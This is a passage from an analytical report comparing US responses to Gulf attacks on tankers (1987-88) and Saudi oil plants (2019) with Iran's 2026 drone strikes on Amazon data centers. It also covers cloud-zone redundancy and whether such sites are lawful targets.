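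The United States responded with Operation Nimble Archer. Reagan's report to Congress, published by the American Presidency Project as *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1987), dates the operation to 7 a.m. Washington time on October 19, though some accounts give October 18. American warships warned the Iranians on the Rashadat platform, an armed structure in international waters, and let them leave before destroying it. American forces also boarded a second platform, which its crew had abandoned.

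On April 14, 1988, the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine east of Bahrain. The explosion tore open the hull and injured ten sailors. Four days later, in Operation Praying Mantis, American ships and aircraft destroyed two more platforms, sank an Iranian frigate and a missile boat, and crippled a second frigate. More than 50 Iranians died, as did the two crewmen of an American helicopter that crashed.

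At the end of April the new defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, widened the commitment. American forces could now help a friendly neutral ship under any flag if it was under attack and asked for help, provided a warship was near enough and its mission allowed it. The change did not entitle those ships to an escort.

On July 3 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran accepted the UN's ceasefire terms two weeks later, the war ended in August, and the navy escorted the operation's last tanker in September.

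### Two tankers in the same anchorage

The Sungari belonged to the OMI Corporation of New York but flew the Liberian flag, as many American-owned ships did to avoid American taxes and crew rules. A missile set it on fire at Kuwait's main oil terminal with nearly 200,000 tons of crude aboard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Missile Strikes U.S.-Owned Tanker in Gulf*, nobody was seriously hurt, and four of the reflagged Kuwaiti tankers were waiting to load nearby. About a day later, a second missile hit the Sea Isle City, one of the eleven reflagged tankers, in the same anchorage. It injured 18 men and left the American captain in critical condition.

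Neither ship had American protection at the time. The navy's orders covered only ships flying the American flag, and its duty to escort them applied only in international waters, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Missile Attacks Spotlight Loopholes in Gulf Policy* (1987). The Sungari was in Kuwaiti waters and did not fly the American flag. The Sea Isle City did, but its escorts had delivered it to Kuwait that Tuesday and left.

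In his letter to Congress, Reagan presented Nimble Archer as a response to the attack on the Sea Isle City, which he called "a U.S.-flag tanker." He mentioned other neutral vessels only as part of a series of Iranian attacks. His public statement of the same day also stressed missiles and mines that had hit American-flagged ships (Reagan Library, 1987). The United States did not retaliate separately for the attack on the Sungari. When American owners asked the government to protect their foreign-flagged ships, a senior official told the Los Angeles Times, "It's just not going to happen," because the navy would need far more vessels. A Chevron executive complained that such ships carried 40 percent of the Gulf oil bound for the United States.

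The two attacks are not a clean test because Washington had only a day to respond to the Sungari attack before the second missile hit, and only the second caused serious casualties. Other incidents help separate these effects. An Iranian gunboat had earlier set fire to the Peconic, another American-owned tanker with a Liberian flag, and the White House expressed regret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Gunboat Attacks U.S. Tanker in Persian Gulf*.

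| Ship | Owner | Flag | People hurt | American response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peconic | American company | Liberian | None | Words |
| Bridgeton | Kuwait, through an American company | American | None | No reprisal |
| Sungari | American company | Liberian | None seriously | No separate reprisal |
| Sea Isle City | Kuwait, through an American company | American | 18 | One platform destroyed |
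| Samuel B. Roberts | US Navy | American | 10 | Attack on Iranian warships and platforms |

In these five cases, private American ownership alone never brought a military response. The American flag did not guarantee one either, since the United States did not retaliate for the mining of the Bridgeton in July. It did retaliate after an attack injured people aboard the Sea Isle City, an American-flagged tanker that had been Kuwaiti property until that summer. By then it also had firmer evidence against Iran. Five incidents cannot prove a rule, but legal status clearly mattered more than who had paid for the ship.

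The Sea Isle City case also shows that a promise to punish can cover attacks that a promise to defend does not. Under the rules Weinberger described, a commander on the scene could use force at once to stop an attack on an American-flagged ship, but any further action needed approval from the top of the government. The navy had no duty to escort the tanker in port, but Reagan still chose to retaliate for the attack.

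Iran later sued over the platforms. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defense because the United States had not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it, according to the court's summary, *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)*. The judges doubted that Iran could have aimed a missile at the Sea Isle City in particular from so far away. They also noted that another tanker in the case did not fly the American flag, whatever its ownership, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. Iran did not win compensation either. The court found that the American attacks had not interrupted any oil trade between the two countries, because the first platforms were under repair and an American embargo had stopped the trade before the second attack, according to UN News' *International Court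 of Justice* (2003).

### Whether the operation deterred Iran

The argument that reflagging deterred Iran rests on Iran's behavior around American warships. For four years before the summer of 1987, the navy had escorted between four and ten American-flagged ships a month, and neither Iran nor Iraq had attacked any of them. No other vessel had been attacked near an American warship. Kuwaiti oil continued to reach the market, and Iranian attacks on neutral ships fell sharply after Operation Praying Mantis.

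Iran was losing the land war during the same months, which may also explain that decline. On almost the same day as Praying Mantis, Iraqi troops recaptured the Faw Peninsula, from which Iran was thought to have fired its missiles at Kuwait. It is therefore hard to say how much of Iran's restraint at sea, or its acceptance of a ceasefire, was due to the American navy.

The evidence that Iran changed its methods is stronger. Weinberger warned in June 1987 that Iran might turn to attacks that were hard to trace, including mines outside Kuwaiti ports, and the Bridgeton hit a mine the following month. MEES's *Iran Attacks Two Tankers in Kuwait Territorial Waters* (1987) reports that the October missiles were Iran's first hits on tankers inside those waters. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, complained that Iran was nibbling "around the edges" of the policy. The U.S. Naval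 Institute's *Tanker War* (1988) counts 47 attacks on shipping in the Gulf in 1985, 111 in 1986 and 179 in 1987. Iraq carried out many of them, so the total does not measure Iranian behavior, but the escorts did not calm the Gulf in their first year.

Aspin may have credited Iran with too much precision. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Blasts Iran for 'Outrageous' Gulf Act* (1987) quotes a Western source who thought the Iranians had hoped to hit any ship near the terminal. Even so, the American flag did not deter them from firing into an anchorage where tankers flying it were waiting. Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, would not admit to the attack and said that only the Almighty knew where the missile had come from.

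The sequence of events also supports the view that the operation drew the United States into a war it had meant to stay out of. In June 1987 the administration saw no clear sign of imminent hostilities and planned to add three ships to a small Gulf squadron, but at the peak it had more than 30 warships there. Within ten months of Weinberger's report the American and Iranian navies had fought an open battle, and less than three months later the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Supporters of the policy could answer that each fight was limited, that the United States avoided a general war with Iran, and that leaving Kuwait to rely on Moscow for protection would also have been dangerous.

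These three accounts fit together fairly well. The flag and the escorts made open attacks on the convoys unattractive, so Iran used mines and fired at ships in port. These attacks eventually injured people on American-flagged ships, and Washington then had to fight or show that the flag gave little protection. The first reprisal, which destroyed an Iranian platform after giving its crew time to leave, was probably too mild to stop the mining, as an Iranian mine nearly sank a frigate six months later.

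### Escorts without a new flag in 2026

Fighting returned to the Strait of Hormuz after a new war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and Iranian forces mined the usual shipping lanes. In early May President Trump announced Project Freedom, a plan to escort commercial ships. Iran responded with attacks that threatened a ceasefire, and Trump dropped the plan after regional allies asked him to, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Looks to Unblock Hormuz With Quiet Version of Project Freedom* (2026). The U.S. military then began guiding willing ships along the Omani coast with their transponders off. It shot down drones aimed at merchant ships while insisting that its forces "are not escorting."

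The distinction did not last long. By June 12, American forces were sometimes escorting more than 20 ships a night, Bloomberg reported in *US Ships Escort Oil Tankers Through Hormuz at Night, Burgum Says* (2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, later said it had helped 1,300 vessels carrying 660 million barrels of oil through the Strait of Hormuz since May, according to Hilotin in *1,300 commercial vessels transited Strait of Hormuz since May 2026*.

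Iran again found gaps in American protection. From July 7 to mid-July it attacked about five ships in Omani waters covered by the American scheme, and some companies stopped using the route, according to Geo News' *Shipping firms avoid US-guided Hormuz route after Iranian attacks* (2026). It was unclear whether all five were sailing under American guidance. In September the United States asked tankers to sail only at set times if they wanted guaranteed protection, Reuters reported in *US Limits Air Defense Time Slots For Tankers Sailing Through Hormuz* (2026).

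Escorts returned in 2026, but reflagging apparently did not, as none of these reports mentions a ship changing its registration to qualify. Washington was offering help to shippers who would coordinate with it, which is closer to Carlucci's policy of April 1988 than to the reflagging deal with Kuwait.

### What a flag for a data center could be

An American company's data center abroad is in much the same position as the Sungari, because its owner is American but it is under another government's jurisdiction, as Amazon's sites were when Iran hit them in 2026. To give such a building the same status as the Sea Isle City, a government would have to invent a substitute for the flag.

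Congress could create a legal status for protected facilities, with a register of them. The conditions set for the tankers in 1987 would suit data centers fairly well. The site would need American owners and an American manager, and would have to pass security inspections. A ban on computing for the armed forces of a country at war would replace the ban on war supplies. Washington could also demand the right to requisition the machines in an emergency, which a host country might find hard to accept. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reports that when Kuwait wanted to take six of its tankers off the American register in 1989, approval was conditional on the ships remaining available to the United States in a national emergency.

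However, a data center cannot gain American nationality through registration, as the tankers did. A ship on the high seas is outside every country's territory, and its flag state may defend it there without another country's permission. A data center is always on the host country's territory, like a tanker in Kuwaiti waters. An attack on the data center is legally an attack on the host, and the United States would normally need the host's request before it could claim to be acting in the host's defense.

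The government could instead own the data center or rent space in it. A missile would then destroy federal property and might kill federal employees, which would make the case more like the Samuel B. Roberts than the Sungari. But if the government runs military or intelligence work there, the building can become a lawful target in wartime. That work also makes the building more valuable to the attacker, so B would rise along with p in the earlier inequality. The ban on war supplies aboard the reflagged tankers was meant to avoid this problem by leaving Iran no legal reason to stop or attack them.

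The easiest substitute is a public promise to protect particular named sites. It requires no change of owner or tenant, but only the government's reputation backs it, and naming the protected sites also shows an attacker which others it can hit at less risk. Aspin objected that protecting eleven tankers left Iran free to attack hundreds of other ships. A vaguer promise leaves unclear what is covered. Weinberger's report of June 1987 said that American forces would protect "U.S. ships, facilities or personnel" wherever anyone threatened them, but four months later the owners of the tanker Sungari learned that their ship was not included.

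Any of these measures could make retaliation more likely, but none would protect a data center as the escort protected tankers. A convoy works because a ship is in danger for a limited time on a known route, so a navy can gather its defenses around it and then move on to the next one. Even this limited task strained American air defenses in September 2026, when tankers had to keep to a timetable. A data center stays in place, so air-defense batteries would have to protect it all year. The host would have to agree to accept those batteries, and would also want them for its bases and oil plants.

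The Sea Isle City in port is the better comparison for a data center. Its escorts had gone, leaving its defense to Kuwait, whose troops fired a small missile with a range of little more than two miles and missed. Iran could plausibly say that it had not singled out the Sea Isle City among the ships at anchor, but a state that sends several missiles into a data center at a known address should worry that it will be much harder to claim it was aiming at something else.

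## The 2019 attack on Saudi oil at Abqaiq and Khurais

Early on September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two oil plants in eastern Saudi Arabia accurately enough to make the intended targets clear. The United States blamed Iran within hours. Iran denied involvement, and the United States never struck back. Before 2026, this was the closest precedent for an attack on a Gulf data center because it hit expensive industrial sites at known locations in a country that the United States armed but had no treaty obligation to defend.

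### The damage and the repairs

Abqaiq is the world's largest plant for stabilizing crude oil, which means removing gas, water and sulfur so that refineries can use it. It can process about seven million barrels a day, roughly 7 percent of world output. Khurais is an oil field that produced about 1.5 million barrels a day. Both belong to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company.

Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues (2020) investigated the attack for the UN Security Council in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen*. Between 3:31 and 3:48 a.m., at least four cruise missiles hit four of the five stabilizer towers at Khurais, each at the same point in its lower third. Drones hit Abqaiq at least 18 times in nine minutes and damaged nine of its eleven separator tanks. Three more missiles fell in the desert. Abqaiq had short-range air defenses, but they apparently shot nothing down. About 200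 people were at Khurais, and nobody reported a death at either site.

Saudi output fell overnight from 9.8 million barrels a day to 4.1 million, a loss of almost 60 percent, or about 5 percent of world supply. When markets opened on Monday, the price of oil jumped by almost a fifth, the largest surge since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The price soon fell again because Aramco kept exporting from storage and made repairs quickly. Abqaiq was processing two million barrels a day within 48 hours, and the government promised full production by the end of the month. In late September Saudi capacity was reportedly still 700,000 barrels a day below its maximum.

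### Who fired the weapons

The Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement that Saudi Arabia had been fighting since 2015, claimed the attack. Their spokesman said they had used ten drones, with help from people inside Saudi Arabia. Investigators counted at least 18 drones and seven missiles.

Gunaratne and colleagues tested the claim by estimating each weapon's range. They divided its fuel capacity by the rate at which its engine burned fuel to get the flight time, then multiplied that by its speed.

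| | Drone | Drone with a possible second tank | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel (liters) | 25 | 35 | 212 |
| Flight time | About 3 hours | About 4¼ hours | About 68 minutes |
| Speed (km/h) | 180–210 | 180–210 | About 735 |
| Maximum range (km) | 540–630 | 760–900 | About 800 |
| Distance from Houthi territory to the plant it hit (km) | About 1,200 | About 1,200 | About 1,000 |

The range estimates are rough, because the investigators had incomplete information about the weapons' weight and aerodynamics, but even the longest is too short for a launch from Houthi territory. The weapons also arrived from the north, and a detour around the plants would have used still more fuel. Gunaratne and colleagues concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack, but did not say who had.

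After a second UN inquiry examined the debris, the UN's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) concluded that the missiles and drones were "of Iranian origin." Manufacturers had exported parts of the missiles' fuel system to Iran in 2018 and a drone's ignition coil in 2016. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said the United States had coerced the UN staff into relying on forged documents, according to the International Crisis Group.

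The weapons' Iranian origin does not by itself prove that Iranians fired them, because the Houthis seem to have launched the same types from Yemen in other attacks. The launch site also remained uncertain, and the Washington Institute listed an Iranian coastal base, a vessel at sea, a site deep inside Saudi Arabia, and Iran's Farsi Island as possibilities. Still, Iran had the weapons and the skill and was within range, and no other suspect clearly met all three conditions. Britain, France and Germany said on September 23 that there was no plausible explanation other than Iranian responsibility.

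An unnamed American official claimed that Iran's supreme leader had approved the attack only on condition that Iran could deny it. If so, the denial did not have to last long. Japan's defense minister still accepted the Houthis' claim of responsibility three days after the attack, and the UN's finding on the weapons came nine months later, long after Washington had settled on its response.

### What the United States did

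Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran on the day of the attack. President Trump wrote the next day that the American military was "locked and loaded" but was waiting for the Saudis to say who was responsible and on what terms to proceed.

On September 16, President Trump told reporters, "That was an attack on Saudi Arabia, and that wasn't an attack on us," according to the White House transcript. He said he had not promised to protect the Saudis but would certainly help them, and that they would have to pay for any help. He wanted definite proof of who had done it, but also said that "we pretty much already know." He said the five-dollar rise in the price of oil was not a problem and that the United States was now the world's largest producer.

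The U.S. Treasury imposed the sanctions on September 20 under a counterterrorism order, accusing Iran's central bank of financing the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel army (*Treasury Sanctions Iran's Central Bank and National Development Fund*). Trump called these the highest sanctions ever imposed on a country and also said that restraint "shows far more strength," according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Slaps 'Highest Sanctions Ever' On Iran After Saudi Oil Attack* (2019). But the central bank was already under American sanctions, which is why the law firm Davis Polk called the new ones "additional" in a client note, *U.S. Imposes Additional Sanctions on Central Bank of Iran* (2019). In the earlier inequality, C counts only the cost that a strike adds, and Iran was already bearing much of the cost of these sanctions.

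After the attack, the United States sent forces in stages to deter further strikes by denial, that is, by making them less likely to succeed. In late September the Pentagon announced one Patriot air-defense battery, four radars and about 200 personnel (U.S. Department of Defense, *DOD Statement on Deployment of U.S. Forces and Equipment*, 2019). On October 11 it added two more Patriot batteries, a THAAD system for intercepting ballistic missiles, and two fighter squadrons. The Pentagon put the total at 3,000 personnel sent or extended within a month, according to Inside Defense.

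Reuters' *U.S. carried out secret cyber strike on Iran* (2019) cites two officials who said the United States also responded covertly, with a cyber operation in late September against Iran's ability to spread "propaganda." One of them said it had affected physical hardware, according to the fuller text that NDTV carried. The operation was more limited than others against Iran that year, and Iran's communications minister dismissed the report. Even if it happened as the officials described, a secret response to a public attack could do little to show other governments that attacking a Gulf partner has serious consequences.

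### One death in Iraq

On December 27, 2019, rockets hit an Iraqi base near Kirkuk that housed American troops. They wounded several soldiers and killed Nawres Hamid, an American civilian interpreter. Washington blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports, and the militia denied responsibility. Two days later American aircraft bombed five of its sites in Iraq and Syria, killing about 25 people.

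The militia's supporters then attacked the American embassy compound in Baghdad. On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, who ran the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops (RNZ, 2020). No Americans died, but doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 service members. Trump added sanctions but ordered no further strike.

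President Trump had also decided against striking Iran in June 2019, before the Abqaiq attack. After Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft, he approved a strike on Iranian missile batteries, then canceled it at the last minute. ABC News (2019) attributes the reversal to concerns about casualties and proportionality.

| Attack | What it hit | Americans killed | Who admitted it | American military strike |
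|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | US Navy drone | 0 | Iran | Approved, then canceled |
| September 2019 | Saudi state oil plants | 0 | Houthis, implausibly | None |
| December 2019 | Iraqi base housing US troops | 1 | Nobody | Militia sites, then Soleimani |
| January 2020 | Iraqi bases housing US troops | 0 | Iran | None |

### Why Washington held back

Of the four attacks, only the one that caused a death brought American strikes. Pompeo had reportedly warned Iran in May 2019, through Iraqi leaders, that killing even one American service member would bring a military response. If so, the threshold was a deliberate policy as well as an emotional reaction. Surveys find that soldiers' deaths add only a little to public support for war, but a president does not need much public pressure to carry out a threat that his own government has made. The evidence is still thin, with four incidents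 in eight months under one president. Other events may also have influenced the American response, since the December rockets followed weeks of similar attacks and the assault on the embassy came between Hamid's death and Soleimani's.

Uncertainty about who was responsible explains much less of Trump's restraint. He did not strike after the attacks of June and January, which Iran openly claimed, but he struck within two days of the December rocket attack, which nobody claimed. In September his demand for proof gave him time, and doubts among allies would have made a joint response harder, but his own officials decided almost at once who was responsible.

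None of the four attacks hit a treaty ally, so these cases cannot show how much the lack of a treaty mattered. Saudi Arabia had relied on a looser commitment, President Carter's 1980 declaration that the United States would use force if necessary to repel an outside power's attempt to gain control of the Gulf. The 2019 raid damaged two plants and seized nothing, so it hardly fit that description. A treaty would not have compelled Trump to bomb Iran, but it would have made it harder for him to say that the attack had nothing to do with an American promise.

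Trump clearly wanted to avoid a war, and said so. That probably influenced all four decisions, but it cannot fully explain them, because he ordered the killing of Soleimani, which carried a much greater risk of war than hitting a missile battery.

The fast repairs don't explain Trump's first reaction, because he distinguished between Saudi Arabia and "us" on September 16, the day before Saudi officials announced the faster repair schedule. By September 20, when he chose sanctions, falling oil prices may have reduced the pressure to do more. If Abqaiq had stayed shut for six months, he might have decided differently.

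Saudi reluctance is the hardest explanation to judge. ABC News reported that American officials had already concluded that Iran was responsible but wanted the Saudis to come forward and ask for help. On September 18 the Saudi military said that Iran had "unquestionably sponsored" the attack, but that investigators were still determining the launch site. Later that month Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told an American interviewer that a war with Iran would ruin the world economy and that he preferred a political solution. The Saudis may have held Washington back, or they may have kept quiet because they doubted that Washington would protect them from Iranian retaliation. In Iraq, American forces bombed the militia over the government's objections, so a host's reluctance does not always stop the United States when its own people have died.

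### What Gulf governments concluded

The Gulf states began using diplomacy as well as American weapons to protect themselves from Iran. The United Arab Emirates had started before the Abqaiq attack, sending coast guard officials to Tehran in July 2019. After the attack, the Houthis offered Saudi Arabia a truce, and by the end of the year both sides had acknowledged that they were in talks. Gunaratne and colleagues found that long-range Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia had declined in the meantime.

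The calm ended in January 2022, when Houthi drones and missiles killed three people in Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials complained that American support had come slowly, and that summer the UAE announced the return of its ambassador to Tehran. Saudi and Iranian officials had been meeting in Baghdad since 2021, and in March 2023 their governments agreed in Beijing to restore the diplomatic relations cut in 2016.

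The Beijing agreement came three and a half years after the attack, too late to be treated simply as a result of American restraint in 2019. Saudi Arabia also had other reasons for it, since the war in Yemen was expensive and the crown prince wanted foreign investors for his economic program. The Saudis stayed aligned with the United States, accepting more American troops in 2019 and later seeking a formal defense treaty. If the attack was meant to separate them from Washington, it made them want a firmer American commitment, along with better relations with Iran in case that commitment failed. Those relations gave them only limited protection, since Iran attacked Gulf states again in the 2026 war.

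There is a good case that restraint was prudent. An American strike on Iran might have provoked more missile attacks on the same plants, which the Saudis had just failed to protect. The direct cost to the United States was small, and Saudi oil production recovered within weeks. That December, Aramco sold shares in the largest initial public offering to date.

Critics reply that the harm came later, because Iran had learned that it could hit a major American partner and suffer little in return. They can point to the rockets fired near Kirkuk three months afterward. But militias were firing at American bases for their own reasons, and Iran was under pressure from sanctions throughout, so the connection is plausible at most. Iran could reasonably have concluded that p was low for a precise attack on a partner's property that killed no Americans.

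### An AI campus instead of an oil plant

An attack on a large AI campus might do more lasting damage than the one on Abqaiq did. Aramco could patch pipes and tanks, bypass damaged units and ship in parts from the United States and Europe. Burned AI chips can't be repaired, and replacements for large power transformers can take years to arrive. An attacker with missiles as accurate as those used at Khurais could hit just the transformers or the cooling plant.

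Spare capacity protected oil customers in 2019, but it would be hard to protect data center customers the same way. Oil from storage can replace oil from Abqaiq, but nobody can store computing power for later use. Some work can move to other data centers if they have idle machines, but owners try to avoid idle machines because they earn nothing. A company that keeps recent backups elsewhere could resume a training run, but only after finding another cluster of similar size. The pressure on Washington could therefore last longer than in September 2019, but it would come from a few companies and their customers, whereas an oil shock affects every driver.

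American ownership would make Trump's distinction harder to repeat, but it would not guarantee a strike. Trump canceled one after Iran destroyed a US Navy aircraft. Ownership may also be mixed. Under plans announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. A president could call an attack on such a site an attack on the UAE to justify staying out, or stress the American operators to justify acting.

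The presence of American staff would probably matter more, judging by Washington's response to Hamid's death in December 2019. Hamid was a civilian, but he died on a base among American soldiers, and the deaths of engineers at a commercial site might not bring the same response. An attacker could also try to spare the staff by striking at night and aiming away from the offices. At least 22 weapons hit their targets at Abqaiq and Khurais without a reported death, but Iran could not have been sure of that outcome beforehand. An attacker at a site with American engineers would run the same risk of killing someone, and Washington has retaliated for an American's death before.

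## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that weekend. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that hosted them, and its targets included airports, hotels, and oil and gas plants, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. On the second day of the war, Iranian drones began damaging data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Iran had denied attacking Abqaiq, but its Revolutionary Guards explained on state media why they had attacked the data centers.

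### Three sites in two days

AWS's outage log (2026) gives the clearest timeline. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building, including its generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Amazon first described the event as a local power problem. It mentioned the objects about five hours after the strike, and drones a day and a half after it.

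On the morning of March 2, within minutes of each other, Amazon began investigating failures at a second site in the UAE and at one in Bahrain. It later confirmed that drones had hit both UAE sites directly and that another had landed close enough to the Bahrain site to damage it. The strikes damaged structures and power equipment, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

Most press accounts date all three strikes to March 1. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, places the two UAE strikes before sunrise that day, which does not fit Amazon's log. The log does not record when the second UAE strike happened, but the second site failed about 17 hours after the first strike. On the first afternoon, Amazon was still advising customers to move work to its other UAE sites, one of which failed the next morning.

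RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the UAE sites. Iranian weapons had been fairly precise elsewhere in the Gulf, and a data center is a large target for a Shahed drone. The order may have come from Iran's surviving leaders or from a junior commander acting alone.

### Why losing two zones defeated the design

Amazon groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon separates the zones "by a meaningful distance" but keeps them within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them almost instantly. A fire or a failed substation should disable only one zone, and the others can take over its work.

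The design worked on March 1. Amazon's main storage service, S3, which can survive the total loss of one zone, kept running normally after the first strike. Amazon said customers who had spread their applications across the zones noticed nothing. Other customers rushed to rent machines in the two remaining zones, where some types of machine became hard to get.

When the second zone failed, S3 began rejecting many requests to store or retrieve data. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, including in the undamaged zone, and their management console stopped working properly. Cloud systems commonly keep copies of data in several zones and record a change only when a majority of the copies agree, so one surviving zone cannot record changes alone. It also lacks the capacity to handle the load of all three. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and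 Cloud Disruptions* concludes that losing two zones broke the standard recovery plans of customers who had relied on several zones in one region.

The underlying weakness is an assumption that zones fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that each zone has a 1 percent chance of a long outage in a given year, that the outages are unrelated, and that any two in the same year overlap. The chance of losing at least two of the three is

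3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

Now suppose war is the only danger, its chance is 1 percent, and an attacker would have an even chance of knocking out each zone. Each zone is safer than before, with a 0.5 percent chance of loss. But the chance of losing at least two has risen to 0.5 percent, about 17 times the earlier figure. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Placing zones 100 kilometers apart protects against a fire but does little against a drone that has already crossed the Gulf.

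The Record reported that the strikes disrupted roughly 60 AWS services. Customers had trouble using three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. AP found the disruption localized and limited, unlike earlier software faults at Amazon that had interrupted services around the world.

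### Bahrain goes offline, and Amazon gives up on the data

Amazon still had two working zones in Bahrain after March 2. On April 1 the Bahraini interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, without naming the company. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). IBTimes India places the strike at the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that hosts Amazon-linked equipment, but the reporting for this detail is weaker. Amazon has said only that a second Bahrain zone suffered a "disruption" in April and that the whole region then became unavailable. The April 1 attack is the obvious cause, though Amazon has not publicly connected the two.

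On March 2, Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day. On April 30, with a ceasefire in effect, it said they would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Amazon had stopped charging for some services in both regions.

On September 15 Amazon announced that some customer data was permanently lost. In the UAE, it could not restore data stored only in the first availability zone (AZ) to fail. In Bahrain, it could not restore data stored only in that region, because the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand."

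| Location | First failure | Known cause | Position on September 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, first zone | March 1 | Direct drone strike | Data lost |
| UAE, second zone | March 2 | Direct drone strike | Recovery work continuing |
| UAE, third zone | Running in March, with some services impaired | Dependence on the other two | Recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain, first zone | March 2 | Drone strike nearby | Data lost |
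| Bahrain, second zone | April | Probably the April 1 attack | Data lost, as in the rest of the region |

Most customers avoided permanent loss. Amazon had urged them to leave after the first strikes, and most of those in Bahrain moved before the second zone failed. Those who waited had few options. On May 6, the database company MongoDB told its customers that it could neither run nor move their systems in Bahrain, and that there was no way to recover data stored only there (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). Moving abroad may also have been difficult for banks or agencies legally required to keep data inside the country. RUSI thinks the strikes challenge the idea that local storage makes a country's data safer.

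Saudi oil production recovered within weeks of the attack on Abqaiq, but neither Amazon region had returned to normal service after six and a half months. The comparison is not exact because the war delayed repairs, but service did not recover quickly after the ceasefire either. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

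### The claimed strike on Oracle

On April 2 the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit two American data centers, Amazon's in Bahrain and Oracle's in Dubai. The Dubai government's media office called the report of a strike on Oracle false, according to Xinhua's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026).

A day after the denial, the same office confirmed a "minor incident" in which debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business park, and injured nobody, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. An Iranian weapon was therefore probably flying toward that part of Dubai. But nobody else has confirmed Iran's claim that it struck an Oracle data center, and the known damage was to the outside of a building.

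Iran had reason to exaggerate the strikes because it wanted to show that it had carried out its threats against American technology companies. Dubai had reason to play them down because it wanted to reassure investors. Amazon's log is better evidence than either government's statements, because a company gains little by exaggerating its own outages.

### Iran's reasons

After the March strikes, Iranian state television said the aim was to expose the data centers' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities," The Intercept reported. The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon in Bahrain because it ran computing work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment.

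Part of the claim is plausible. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which is worth up to $9 billion. RUSI adds that Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, American military software built by Palantir. But none of this shows that any military work was done in Bahrain. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware, said that government work at two of the Pentagon's higher security levels stays in facilities on American soil. He accepted that the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational material.

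RUSI judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. Iran hit both UAE sites directly. Its stated reason for attacking the Bahrain site was more specific, but the damage there came from a drone that landed nearby and may have been meant for something else.

By April the Guards' stated reasons had changed. In a statement carried by bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai* (2026), they called Amazon and Oracle "espionage" firms, presented the strikes as revenge for the assassination of Iranians and spoke of "disabling the terror machine." Iran's military command described the whole wave of attacks that day as a response to American and Israeli strikes on Iran's two largest steel plants, according to Channels TV's *Iran Claims Strikes On UAE, Bahrain, Israel* (2026). Military computing may still have been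 one motive, but the Guards were ready to hit Amazon for other reasons.

RUSI suggests three motives that would apply whatever the servers were used for. The Gulf states had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and an attack on a data center damages their reputation as a safe place to invest. Technology companies also drive the American stock market, so hitting them puts pressure on President Trump. Finally, when a payment app stops working, people far from any military base notice the war. The first motive comes close to a wedge strategy, because it involves punishing the host for its connection to the United States.

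### When a data center is a lawful target

The laws of war allow an attack on an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the object is civilian. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that legality depends on whether "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is serving military operations. A company's contract with the Pentagon therefore does not make all of its buildings lawful targets.

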